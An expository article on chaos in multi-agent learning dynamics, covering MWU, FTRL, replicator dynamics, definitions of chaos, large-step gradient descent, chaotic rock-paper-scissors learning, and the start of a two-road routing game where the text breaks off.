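# Chaos in multi-agent learning: why chaotic learners are hard to predict and control

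## What does it mean for a learning system to be chaotic?

Chaos in multi-agent learning is irregular, never-repeating behaviour that can arise when several agents keep adjusting to one another. Even if each agent follows a simple, fixed rule with no randomness, two runs that start almost alike can drift apart until they have little in common. Researchers study this using game theory, machine learning and the mathematics of dynamical systems, mostly in very small games because those are the ones they can prove results about.

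A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a fixed rule for how the state changes over time. Examples include planets moving under gravity and the number of bees in a colony from year to year. Agents that learn from one another also form a dynamical system, once we fix a game and a learning rule. *Chaos on the interval* (Ruette, 2015) recounts how Edward Lorenz accidentally discovered the central phenomenon of chaos in the early 1960s, when two very close starting values gave totally different results in his weather model. The word "chaos" entered mathematics in 1975, in a paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke.

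### From a game to a dynamical system

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from Player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who always shows heads is easy to exploit, so it is better to randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action. With only two actions, each player's strategy can be described by the probability of showing heads, $x$ for Player 1 and $y$ for Player 2. Player 1 then expects to win $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ points per round, and Player 2 expects to lose the same amount.

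A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has exactly one, at $x=y=\tfrac12$. The definition doesn't cover how players would reach the equilibrium, so we also need a learning rule.

One of the most widely used is the multiplicative weights update (MWU). After each round, every action's probability shrinks by a factor that depends exponentially on what the action cost, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

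$$x_{t+1}(a)=\frac{x_t(a)\,e^{-\eta c_t(a)}}{\sum_b x_t(b)\,e^{-\eta c_t(b)}}$$

Here $c_t(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ in round $t$ (a payoff counts as a negative cost), and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the player reacts. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) writes the factor as $(1-\epsilon)^{c_t(a)}$, which is the same rule with $\eta=\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$.

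Suppose $\eta=0.5$, Player 1 plays heads and tails equally often ($x=0.5$), and Player 2 plays heads with probability $y=0.6$. Heads earns Player 1 an average of 0.2 and tails loses 0.2, so $x$ rises to 0.55. Player 2 keeps $y$ at 0.6 because both actions earn the same against an even opponent. In the next round $x$ rises to 0.60, and Player 2, who wants the coins to differ, lowers $y$ to 0.58. The pair $(x,y)$ is the state of the system, and the two update rules together are the learning dynamics. The sequence of states, here (0.50, 0.60), (0.55, 0.60), (0.60, 0.58), is a trajectory. If each player had ten actions, the state would need eighteen numbers instead of two.

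MWU belongs to a larger family called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). An FTRL player adds up what each action would have earned so far and plays the best response to those totals, minus a penalty $h$ that keeps the strategy mixed:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\Big\{\eta\sum_{s\le t}\langle v_s,x\rangle-h(x)\Big\}$$

The vector $v_s$ lists the payoff of every action in round $s$, and $\langle v_s,x\rangle$ is what strategy $x$ would have earned on average in that round. With the penalty $h(x)=\sum_a x(a)\ln x(a)$, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely, the formula reduces to MWU. For penalties that get steep enough near zero probability, FTRL doesn't need the whole history, because the current strategy contains all the information needed for the next update.

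The third rule, replicator dynamics, runs in continuous time:

$$\dot x(a)=x(a)\,\big[v(a)-u(x)\big]$$

An action's share grows in proportion to the gap between its payoff $v(a)$ and the average payoff $u(x)$. MWU reduces to this rule as its steps become tiny. For small $\eta$, the factor $e^{\eta v(a)}$ is close to $1+\eta v(a)$, and after normalizing, the update moves $x(a)$ by about $\eta\,x(a)[v(a)-u(x)]$. Step size matters a great deal later on because a large step can overshoot.

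The usual yardstick for such rules is regret: how much worse a player did than the best single action in hindsight,

$$R_T=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(x_t),$$

where $u_t(a)$ is the payoff that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$. A player has "no regret" if $R_T/T$ shrinks to zero. In continuous time, FTRL does much better than that. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, restate a known bound under which total regret never exceeds the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. For the replicator rule in matching pennies this is $\ln 2$, about 0.69 of a point, however long the players go on.

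Players with low regret need not end up near equilibrium. Regret is summed over time, so it can stay low even while play cycles or moves chaotically from moment to moment, as *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) points out. Matching pennies is a mild example. Under replicator dynamics the product $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ stays constant, so a trajectory that starts away from equilibrium circles it forever, while the players accumulate hardly any regret.

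### Where trajectories can end up

The simplest long-run behaviour is to stay at a fixed point, a state that the learning dynamics map to itself. A fixed point is attracting if the dynamics converge to it from every sufficiently close starting state. Some fixed points are Nash equilibria, but others are not. Under MWU, an action with probability zero keeps probability zero, so "both always show heads" is a fixed point in matching pennies even though Player 2 would do better by switching to tails.

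A trajectory can also settle into a cycle, visiting the same few states in the same order. Quasiperiodic motion nearly repeats but never does so exactly, like the combined motion of two pendulums whose periods have an irrational ratio. Nearby trajectories stay close together, and a forecaster who knows the periods can predict the motion well. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, call quasiperiodicity benign for this reason.

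Papers on learning often prove a weaker property, Poincaré recurrence, which means that from almost every starting point, the trajectory returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) proves this for continuous-time FTRL in harmonic games, which include matching pennies and similar games. Recurrence rules out convergence, but it does not by itself show whether the motion is orderly or chaotic, because chaotic trajectories can also return.

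Loosely, chaos is bounded motion that never settles or repeats, and in which nearby trajectories separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on chaos lists its ingredients as determinism, nonlinearity, aperiodic behaviour and sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

Chaos is easy to confuse with multistability, the presence of several attractors (sets of states that draw in trajectories from a range of starts). In *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) found a two-route traffic game in which MWU has one attracting cycle of four steps and another of six. Which cycle the drivers settle into depends on where they start. A small change in the start can therefore matter a lot if it switches them to the other cycle, but once they are on either cycle, their behaviour is regular.

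### Two nearby starts in the logistic map

The standard small example of chaos has a single number as its state. The logistic map,

$$x_{t+1}=r\,x_t(1-x_t),$$

can serve as a crude model of a population, with $x$ the population as a fraction of its maximum. It is not far from learning, either: Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a single automated bidder facing reserve prices can follow exactly this map, up to a rescaling. For $r$ between 1 and 3 the population settles at a fixed point. Just above 3 it alternates between two values, then four, then eight, with the doublings crowding together until about $r=3.57$, where chaos first appears.

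At $r=4$, two starts that differ by one part in two thousand go like this:

| Step | Start at 0.2 | Start at 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 11 | 0.5039 | 0.7484 | 0.2444 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 | 0.2467 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

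For the first few steps, either trajectory could be used to forecast the other. By step 13, one population has nearly died out while the other is at three quarters of its maximum. After that, the gap can't keep growing because both values stay between 0 and 1, and it fluctuates irregularly.

This process has no noise, so starting again from exactly 0.2 gives exactly the same numbers. The learning rules above are also deterministic if agents respond to expected payoffs. The players still choose their actions at random, but a fixed rule updates the probabilities. If agents instead learn from the actions they happen to draw, chance affects the learning itself.

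Adding noise can drive learners close to pure strategies, in which a player chooses one action with certainty, rather than simply making learning "more chaotic". Cauvin and colleagues added random shocks to continuous-time FTRL and proved that, in any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. In games like matching pennies, the shocks break up the recurrent motion and push play, on average, towards the edges of the strategy space.

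Computers introduce small errors even when the system they run is deterministic. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, point out that rounding depends on the processor and the compiler, so two machines can run the same learning rule and get different results. They quote the researcher Ali Rahimi's story that the error rate of his team's model went from under 25% to about 99.97% after another team changed a default rounding mode. This anecdote illustrates fragility but is not evidence of chaos in the formal sense.

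### Three formal meanings of chaos

According to Ruette, mathematicians have proposed several definitions of chaos, which are not equivalent in general, and none is the one "good" definition. Three of them recur in work on learning, and a claim of chaos can mean quite different things depending on which one is used.

**The Lyapunov exponent** measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. If $f$ is the map, a tiny gap at $x_t$ gets multiplied by the slope $f'(x_t)$ at the next step. Averaging the logarithm of that factor along a trajectory gives

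$$\lambda=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\ln|f'(x_t)|.$$

A system with more than one dimension has several exponents, and only the largest matters here. For the logistic map at $r=4$, a typical starting value has $\lambda=\ln 2$, so gaps double at each step on average. Doubling a gap of 0.0001 thirteen times gives 0.82, not far from the 0.74 in the table. One more correct decimal digit in the starting value therefore extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

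The common working test for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ in a system that stays bounded. The system must be bounded because a map like $x\mapsto 2x$ also has a positive exponent, since every gap doubles at each step, but its values grow steadily toward infinity. Simulations can only estimate $\lambda$ from a finite run, and some trajectories wander irregularly for a long time before settling into a cycle, so a short run can give a positive estimate for a system that ends up periodic.

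**Li-Yorke chaos** is a statement about pairs of starts. Two points $p$ and $q$ form a Li-Yorke pair if

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}|f^t(p)-f^t(q)|=0\quad\text{and}\quad\limsup_{t\to\infty}|f^t(p)-f^t(q)|>0,$$

where $f^t$ means $f$ applied $t$ times. Their trajectories come arbitrarily close again and again, and each time separate again. The system is Li-Yorke chaotic if there is an uncountable set of starts, a "scrambled set", in which every two points form such a pair. Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem makes this easy to check for a continuous map of an interval to itself: if some point returns to itself after exactly three steps, the map is Li-Yorke chaotic and has cycles of every length.

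However, an uncountable set can have zero length, in which case a randomly chosen starting point will never land in it. The logistic map at $r=3.83$ is an example. It has a three-step cycle, through roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, so the theorem applies and the map is Li-Yorke chaotic. But the cycle attracts almost every starting point. Each trip around it shrinks small gaps between trajectories to about a third of their size, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.37. Two trajectories that have settled on the cycle either stay in step or stay apart, so they can't form a Li-Yorke pair. A simulation would typically wander at first and then repeat the same three values.

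Learning dynamics can also be Li-Yorke chaotic and still settle into a cycle from almost every start. In the two-route game, Chotibut and colleagues proved that MWU becomes Li-Yorke chaotic once demand is large enough, unless the equilibrium splits traffic evenly. The 2026 paper on natural invariant measures shows that if the equilibrium share on one route is a fraction $k/n$ in lowest terms, then for large enough demand an $n$-step cycle attracts almost every start. For example, if a third of drivers use one route at equilibrium and demand is large enough, the system is formally chaotic, but in practice it almost always settles into a pattern that repeats every three days. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) constructs an FTRL rule for which Li-Yorke chaos coexists with an attracting Nash equilibrium.

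**Topological entropy** counts how many different histories a system can produce. Let $N(n,\varepsilon)$ be the largest number of trajectories of length $n$ that an observer can tell apart at resolution $\varepsilon$. Then

$$h(f)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln N(n,\varepsilon),$$

and $h>0$ means that the number grows exponentially with $n$. For the logistic map at $r=4$, each application folds the interval over once, so the graph of $f^n$ has $2^n$ rising or falling stretches and $h=\ln 2$. Chotibut and colleagues give a more intuitive version for their drivers. Write A for each day on which traffic is roughly at equilibrium, B if the first route is overcrowded and C if the second is. If the drivers always settled down, every record would end in an endless run of As. With positive entropy, the number of possible records grows exponentially with their length.

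However, entropy counts all possible histories, including unlikely ones. An interval map has positive entropy exactly when it has a cycle whose length is not a power of two. The map at $r=3.83$ therefore has positive entropy, even though nearly every starting point leads to the same cycle. For interval maps, positive entropy implies Li-Yorke chaos, but the converse is false. *Transitive sensitive subsystems for interval maps* (2019) cites examples by Smítal and Xiong that have Li-Yorke chaos and zero entropy.

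Even so, chaos from typical starts is not rare. Lyubich (2002), in *Almost every real quadratic map is either regular or stochastic*, proved that for almost every parameter value of maps like the logistic one, either a single cycle attracts almost every start, or almost every start wanders irregularly with the same long-run distribution. By rough estimates, cycles account for only about a tenth of the range from $r=3.57$ to 4. Mathematicians have reasons to suspect a similar division for the MWU map, but that remains a conjecture.

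Most of these implications hold only in one dimension. For example, rotating a disc by a third of a turn gives every point except the centre period three, but the rotation is not chaotic. Ruette warns that interval maps are not representative of dynamical systems in general. Even two players with two actions each need a two-dimensional state. In higher dimensions, researchers usually rely instead on estimated Lyapunov exponents, or on definitions made to suit a particular proof.

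Cheung and Tao's "Lyapunov chaos" is one such definition. It requires that near any starting point in a given region there is another whose trajectory separates from the first's exponentially fast for as long as both remain in the region. But Cheung and Tao measure this separation in the players' cumulative payoffs, which can grow without limit, not in their strategies. Under MWU, a player whose best action leads by 20 in cumulative payoff plays it with probability above 0.99999999, and so does a player whose best action leads by 40. Cumulative payoffs can therefore separate exponentially without a noticeable difference in what the agents do.

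## Why can learners that settle alone fail to settle against each other?

A single learner that takes small steps to reduce one fixed loss can't be chaotic, because the loss falls at every step and the learner can never return to where it was. Two learners with opposed goals have no such quantity that both reduce. Steps that are too large can also cause chaos, even in a learner on its own. Taking smaller steps prevents this kind of chaos, but doesn't always prevent the kind that comes from opposed goals.

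### A single learner

Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, moves a parameter $x$ against the slope of a loss $f$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,f'(x_t)$$

The step size $h$ plays the same role as the learning rate $\eta$ in MWU. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds $L$, a standard bound gives

$$f(x_{t+1})\le f(x_t)-h\Big(1-\frac{hL}{2}\Big)f'(x_t)^2.$$

For $h$ below $2/L$, the loss therefore falls at every step unless the slope is zero. A chaotic trajectory would have to stay in a bounded region and keep returning near points where the slope isn't zero. Each visit would lower the loss by at least some fixed amount, which can't continue forever because the loss has a minimum in a bounded region. So a bounded trajectory can only approach points of zero slope. The learner may still reach different minima from different starting points, which is multistability rather than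 chaos.

The bound gives no guarantee for larger steps. Take the loss $f(x)=x^3/3-x^2/2$, which has a minimum at $x=1$. Gradient descent with step size $h$ gives the update $x_{t+1}=(1+h)x_t-hx_t^2$, and measuring $x$ in units of $(1+h)/h$ turns this into the logistic map with $r=1+h$. The learner therefore settles at the minimum when $h$ is below 2. Period doublings begin at $h=2$, and chaos first appears at about $h=2.57$. With $h=3$ and a start at $x=0.5$, the first step goes to 1.25 and lowers the loss from −0.083 to −0.130. The second step overshoots to 0.3125 and raises the loss to −0.039.

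This loss is a little artificial, because it falls without limit for negative $x$, so a learner that starts there diverges. But *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) reports the same period-doubling route to chaos for the loss $w^4/4-w^2/2$, which has two minima and rises on both sides. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) reports period doubling into chaos even for logistic regression, a standard classification method whose loss is convex and so has no separate valleys. In one case, two runs with the same step size but different starting points ended in different cycles, one of two steps and the other of eight.

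Most of the proofs concern maps of a single variable. *From Stability to Chaos* (2023) reduces the training loss of several quadratic regression models to a cubic map, with the step size as its parameter, and follows the map from stability to Li-Yorke chaos. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves Li-Yorke chaos for a loss with fine ripples on top of a broad, smooth valley. A step can be small compared with the valley and still be far too large for the ripples, so whether a step counts as small depends on the curvature the learner encounters.

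### Large steps in neural networks

Since $2/L$ is the limit for a safe step, a step of size $h$ is safe only up to a curvature of $2/h$. When researchers train networks with fairly large steps, the largest curvature of the loss often climbs to about $2/h$ and stays there. Cohen and colleagues named this the edge of stability in 2021. Networks can still learn there, even though the loss no longer falls at every step.

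Jiménez-González and colleagues measured how quickly nearby starts separate in this regime. They trained a small network with 64 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, using all 60,000 training images at every step so that no randomness entered the training. They then repeated the training after changing every initial weight by at most $10^{-8}$. At a step size of 10, the distance between the networks grew exponentially for about 30 steps. The average exponent over 50 different starts was 0.68, so the distance roughly doubled at each step. Training was fastest at a step size of about 7.5, close to where almost every start began to show this sensitivity. These exponents cover only a short, early stretch of training, and the networks went on to learn the task, so the chaos was transient.

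Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, proved more about a simpler problem, in which a learner looks for two vectors $u$ and $v$ whose inner product equals a target $y$. The loss is $\tfrac12(u^\top v-y)^2$. They derived the exact critical step size. For almost every starting point, gradient descent finds a solution if the step size is below this value and fails if it is above. With single numbers instead of vectors, a target of 1 and a start at $u=v=2$, the critical step size is $2/3$. At exactly that step size, the learner alternates forever between $u=v=2$ and $u=v=-2$.

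Near the boundary of the region that converges, arbitrarily close starts can lead to solutions of completely different size, or to the point $u=v=0$, which is a solution only if the target is zero. Liang and Montúfar also proved that the learning dynamics have topological entropy of at least $\ln 3$ and cycles of every length. But almost every start inside the region converges, so the entropy comes from exceptional trajectories, as it did for the logistic map at $r=3.83$. Which solution the learner will reach is hard to predict only for starts near the boundary.

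A penalty on large weights makes the boundary itself fractal, with detail at every scale and an estimated dimension of 1.249. This happens because one update folds a region over itself several times, much as the logistic map folds its interval. Deeper networks trained on real data showed similar sensitivity. In an earlier experiment by Sohl-Dickstein, the set of step sizes that allowed a network to train also looked fractal.

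### Two learners with opposed goals

When MWU learns alone, against a player who never changes strategy, it converges to the best action at any learning rate, so it looks even safer than gradient descent. Each action $a$ has a fixed payoff $v(a)$, and after $t$ rounds its probability is proportional to its initial value times $e^{\eta t v(a)}$. This argument fails when the opponent also learns, because every adjustment by one player changes the other's payoffs.

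The simplest example is a game in which Player 1 picks a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ large, while Player 2 picks $y$ to make it small. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps at the same time,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-h\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ and rotates the state by $\arctan h$. With $h=0.1$, a full turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%. With $h=0.01$, a turn takes about 628 steps but increases the distance by only 3%. In the limit of tiny steps, the players circle at a constant distance.

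The rotation comes from the opposite signs in the two updates. When Player 2 raises $y$, Player 1 gains from raising $x$, but when Player 1 raises $x$, Player 2 gains from lowering $y$. This can't happen if both players follow the slope of one shared function, because the effect of $y$ on the slope in $x$ must then equal the effect of $x$ on the slope in $y$. A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't remove the asymmetry.

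This spiral is not chaotic, even though its Lyapunov exponent is positive. The gap between any two trajectories grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2}$ at each step, but, as with the map $x\mapsto 2x$, all distances grow by the same factor, so a 1% error in the initial distance is still a 1% error after a million steps.

Mixed strategies rule out this kind of endless growth because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Trajectories that separate must eventually turn back, which can produce the folding needed for chaos but doesn't always. Under replicator dynamics in matching pennies, for example, the players circle the equilibrium on closed curves, so their motion is regular. Giving each player a third action raises the dimension of the state space from two to four, which can allow irregular motion.

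### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and a tie earns Player 1 $\epsilon_x$ and Player 2 $\epsilon_y$, both between −1 and 1. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. Viewers prefer sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports, but if both broadcasters show the same kind of programme, one may do it better. The game is zero-sum when $\epsilon_x=-\epsilon_y=\epsilon$. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play all three actions equally often.

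Both players follow replicator dynamics, each facing the other's current strategy. With three actions each, the state has four dimensions. Sato and colleagues showed that the zero-sum game is a Hamiltonian system, the kind that describes planets moving without friction. Its conserved quantity, rewritten in terms of the probabilities, is

$$H=-\tfrac13\ln(x_1x_2x_3\,y_1y_2y_3).$$

So the product of all six probabilities never changes. No trajectory can approach the equilibrium, where the product is largest, or reach the edges, where it is zero. There are also no attractors, because a region of starting points keeps its volume in suitable coordinates, though it can stretch in one direction while shrinking in another.

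At $\epsilon=0$, the ordinary game, the simulations showed only quasiperiodic motion. With $\epsilon>0$, some of these orderly trajectories broke up. The researchers started Player 2 at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and Player 1 at $(0.5,\,x_2,\,0.5-x_2)$, and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent for five values of $x_2$:

| Initial $x_2$ | $\epsilon=0$ | $\epsilon=0.25$ | $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
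| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 0.04 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The exponents at $\epsilon=0$ should be exactly zero, so the first column shows roughly how large the numerical error is. The positive values in the other two columns are well above it. An exponent of 0.049 means that a small gap doubles about every 14 units of time. Five starts are far too few to estimate how much of the strategy space is chaotic, but they show that the same players in the same game can behave regularly or chaotically depending on where they begin. Every chaotic trajectory has regular ones arbitrarily close to it.

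When the game isn't zero-sum, the players drift towards pure strategies and switch from rock to paper to scissors. If the sum of the two tie payoffs is negative, the time they spend near each action grows steadily. If the sum is positive, that time still grows on average, but irregularly.

In the zero-sum game, the players' average long-run payoffs under chaos equal those at equilibrium. But payoffs vary more from moment to moment, so a cautious player would still prefer the equilibrium. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, stress that this chaos is mild compared with the chaos they study in large populations, where trajectories aren't recurrent and average performance gets worse.

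Sato and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or behave chaotically. They reasoned that if a player's strategy moves in a regular way, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit it, so regular motion is a sign that the learning rule is too crude. However, the players in their model never try to forecast each other, so the simulations can't test the conjecture.

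### What forgetting changes

*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives replicator dynamics from a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without knowing the game. Each agent keeps a score for every action. At each update, the score loses a fraction $\alpha$ of its value and gains the latest reward, and the agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{score}}$. Without forgetting ($\alpha = 0$), this is MWU with learning rate $\beta$.

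They then assumed that the agents play many rounds between changes of strategy, so that rewards average out. For the first agent this gives

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i}=\beta\big[(Ay)_i-x^\top Ay\big]+\alpha\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{x_j}{x_i},$$

where $A$ is the agent's payoff matrix and $(Ay)_i$ is the expected payoff of action $i$. The first term is the replicator rule. The second comes from forgetting and is positive for actions that the agent rarely uses, so it pulls the strategy back towards an even mix.

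Even slight forgetting changes the long-run behaviour. With $N$ actions each, the volume of a set of starts now shrinks at a rate of $(N-1)(\alpha_X+\alpha_Y)$, where $\alpha_X$ and $\alpha_Y$ are the two agents' forgetting rates, and trajectories can settle onto attractors. Sato and Crutchfield set both rates to 0.01, so a reward lost half its influence after about 69 updates. When rock-paper-scissors was close to zero-sum, the agents could reach the Nash equilibrium. But with tie payoffs of 0.5 and 0.025 they ended up in a repeating cycle, and with 0.5 and −0.365 they ended up on a chaotic attractor. When the second tie payoff was varied from −1 to 1, the largest exponent was positive over a substantial part of the range. Forgetting can therefore remove the chaos of the zero-sum game, but in nearby games it can produce chaos that draws in trajectories from a range of starts.

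### How MWU spreads nearby starts apart

Both of these models run in continuous time, whereas MWU moves in rounds. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, asked what the rounds add, and answered with a proof that covers almost all two-player zero-sum games. They follow the players' cumulative payoffs instead of their strategies. Let $p_j$ be the total for Player 1's action $j$, multiplied by the learning rate, and $q_k$ the same for Player 2's action $k$. In a zero-sum game with payoff matrix $A$ for Player 1, MWU becomes

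$$p\;\to\;p+\eta\,Ay,\qquad q\;\to\;q-\eta\,A^\top x,$$

where each probability in $x$ is proportional to $e^{p_j}$ and each one in $y$ to $e^{q_k}$.

Now take a small cloud of possible starts and ask how its volume changes in one round. The answer is the determinant of the update's matrix of derivatives. What Player 1 adds to $p$ depends only on Player 2's strategy, and vice versa, so a change in $p$ affects only the increments of $q$. The first-order terms in the determinant vanish, and the volume around each point grows by the factor

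$$1+C\eta^2+O(\eta^4).$$

The outcome then depends on the sign of $C$. Suppose Player 1 draws action $j$ and Player 2 draws action $k$ from their current strategies. Cheung and Piliouras showed that in a zero-sum game, $C$ is the variance of what remains after subtracting the average payoffs of row $j$ and column $k$ under those strategies from the payoff $A_{jk}$. So $C$ can't be negative, and for fully mixed strategies it is zero only in trivial games, where one player's choice doesn't affect which action is best for the other.

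For matching pennies, $C=16\,x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are again the probabilities of heads. At the equilibrium $C=1$, so the growth factor is $1+\eta^2$. Areas in the $xy$ game grow by the same factor, because the two games have the same dynamics close to equilibrium.

As long as every action keeps at least some minimum probability, $C$ stays above a positive constant, and the volume of the cloud grows exponentially. In $d$ dimensions, a cloud of volume $V$ has a point at least $V^{1/d}/2$ away from any given point, so the cloud's width also grows exponentially. Every start therefore has others arbitrarily close to it whose cumulative payoffs move away from its own exponentially fast. Cheung and Tao later studied this behavior, called Lyapunov chaos, in more general games.

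The same estimate shows that the players can't stay in the interior of the strategy space. With payoffs between −1 and 1, no cumulative total changes by more than $\eta$ per round, so the cloud fits in a box whose sides grow only linearly. The box's volume therefore grows only as a power of $t$, which exponential growth would eventually overtake. So every cloud contains a start from which some action's probability falls below the minimum, however small the minimum is, though a smaller one requires a smaller learning rate. Cheung and Piliouras extended the argument to other FTRL rules, to players who use different rules or learning rates, to rates that shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt t$, and to networks of many players.

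The result is very general, but the separation can be slow. In matching pennies with $\eta=0.01$, a small error near equilibrium takes almost 14,000 rounds to double, during which the players circle the equilibrium about 22 times. In units of continuous time, where one unit is $1/\eta$ rounds, the exponent is about $\eta/2=0.005$. The largest exponents in rock-paper-scissors were around ten times that, and they don't disappear as the steps shrink.

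These are two different mechanisms. Replicator dynamics preserve volume, so the chaos that Sato and colleagues found involves stretching in one direction and equal contraction in another. Under MWU, volume expands because the steps have finite size, and this happens even in matching pennies, where the continuous-time motion is regular.

### Games with some common interest

Most games aren't purely competitive. Cheung and Tao extended the volume argument by splitting a two-player game with payoff matrices $A$ and $B$ into two parts:

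$$Z=\frac{A-B}{2},\qquad S=\frac{A+B}{2}.$$

In the first part, Player 1 receives $Z$ and Player 2 receives $-Z$, so their interests are opposed. In the second, both receive $S$, so they want the same thing. The game's coefficient $C$ is the sum of the two parts' coefficients. The zero-sum part can only expand volume and the shared part can only contract it, so the cloud grows when the zero-sum part has the larger effect.

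We can compare them by picking two rows $j,j'$ and two columns $k,k'$ and computing $Z_{jk}+Z_{j'k'}-Z_{jk'}-Z_{j'k}$, which measures how strongly the players' choices interact. Cheung and Tao proved that $C$ is never negative if and only if, for every choice of rows and columns, the absolute value of this combination is at least as large for $Z$ as for $S$. If at least one of these inequalities is strict, they also proved Lyapunov chaos for small enough learning rates wherever all the probabilities stay above a minimum.

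In one of their examples, each player has three actions, and the payoffs range from −8 to 14 with no obvious pattern. The zero-sum part is rock-paper-scissors multiplied by 8. The shared part is a quarter of that matrix, plus terms that depend on only one player's action and don't affect volume. The shared part therefore cancels only one sixteenth of the expansion. The condition often still holds after small changes to the payoffs of such games, so these games aren't isolated exceptions.

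When the game has only the shared part, MWU contracts volume instead. (An "optimistic" version of MWU, which gives extra weight to the latest payoffs, reverses both results.) MWU also contracts volume in potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing action. Bielawski and colleagues point out that in congestion games, when learning is slow enough, the potential falls at every step, much as a single learner's loss does. Fast learning can overshoot here too, as in the standard example, the MWU map for two-route traffic.

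### What this means for the strategies

Cheung and Piliouras concluded that no meaningful prediction is possible about the day-to-day behaviour of these learners. That goes further than their theorem, which is about cumulative payoffs and establishes exponential separation only until the cloud leaves the interior. Their definition of chaos is also broad enough to include many linear systems with simple closed-form solutions, as Cheung and Tao acknowledge in a footnote. The $xy$ spiral counts as chaotic under this definition, although it is easy to forecast.

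Cheung and Piliouras (2020) showed in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* when separation in payoffs carries over to strategies in the interior. Suppose that somewhere in the cloud one player gives every action a probability of at least $\kappa$. Once the cloud's volume is large enough compared with the spread of one cumulative total for each player, the strategies within it must differ by nearly $\kappa$.

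Near the edges, growing volume may not mean that strategies are spreading apart, since large leads all produce nearly the same strategy. The same paper gives an example in which a cloud's volume increases while its strategies converge towards a single point. Shrinking volume doesn't guarantee stability either, because a cloud can get thinner in one direction faster than it gets longer in another.

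The edges matter because MWU moves the players towards them. Bailey and Piliouras, and separately Cheung, had shown that if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every action, MWU moves towards the edges from every start except that equilibrium. The 2020 paper adds that, under mild conditions and with a small enough learning rate, every neighbourhood, even one right next to the equilibrium, contains starts from which both players eventually put almost all their probability on one action each. Such starts could still be rare, since a set can have points in every neighbourhood and still have zero volume.

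The only equilibrium of ordinary rock-paper-scissors is to play all three actions equally often. In a simulation with $\eta=0.005$, after nearly two million rounds, the players still spent roughly a quarter of the next 30,000 rounds almost completely committed to one action. There were 22 such periods, each lasting about 350 rounds, in which each player chose a single action with probability of at least 0.995.

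## How does a simple routing game turn chaotic?

In a congestion game, a choice gets worse for each player as more players make it. The smallest example has two roads. If all the drivers learn by multiplicative weights update (MWU), two numbers determine their behavior, and raising one of them takes the traffic from a steady split to a cycle and then to chaos.

### Two roads and one learning rule

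Every day, a large population of drivers makes the same trip and chooses between two roads. Chotibut and colleagues treat the population as a continuum, so no single driver affects the traffic. Total demand is $N$, and a share $x$ of it takes road 1. The cost of each road rises in proportion to its load:

$$c_1=\alpha Nx,\qquad c_2=\beta N(1-x),$$

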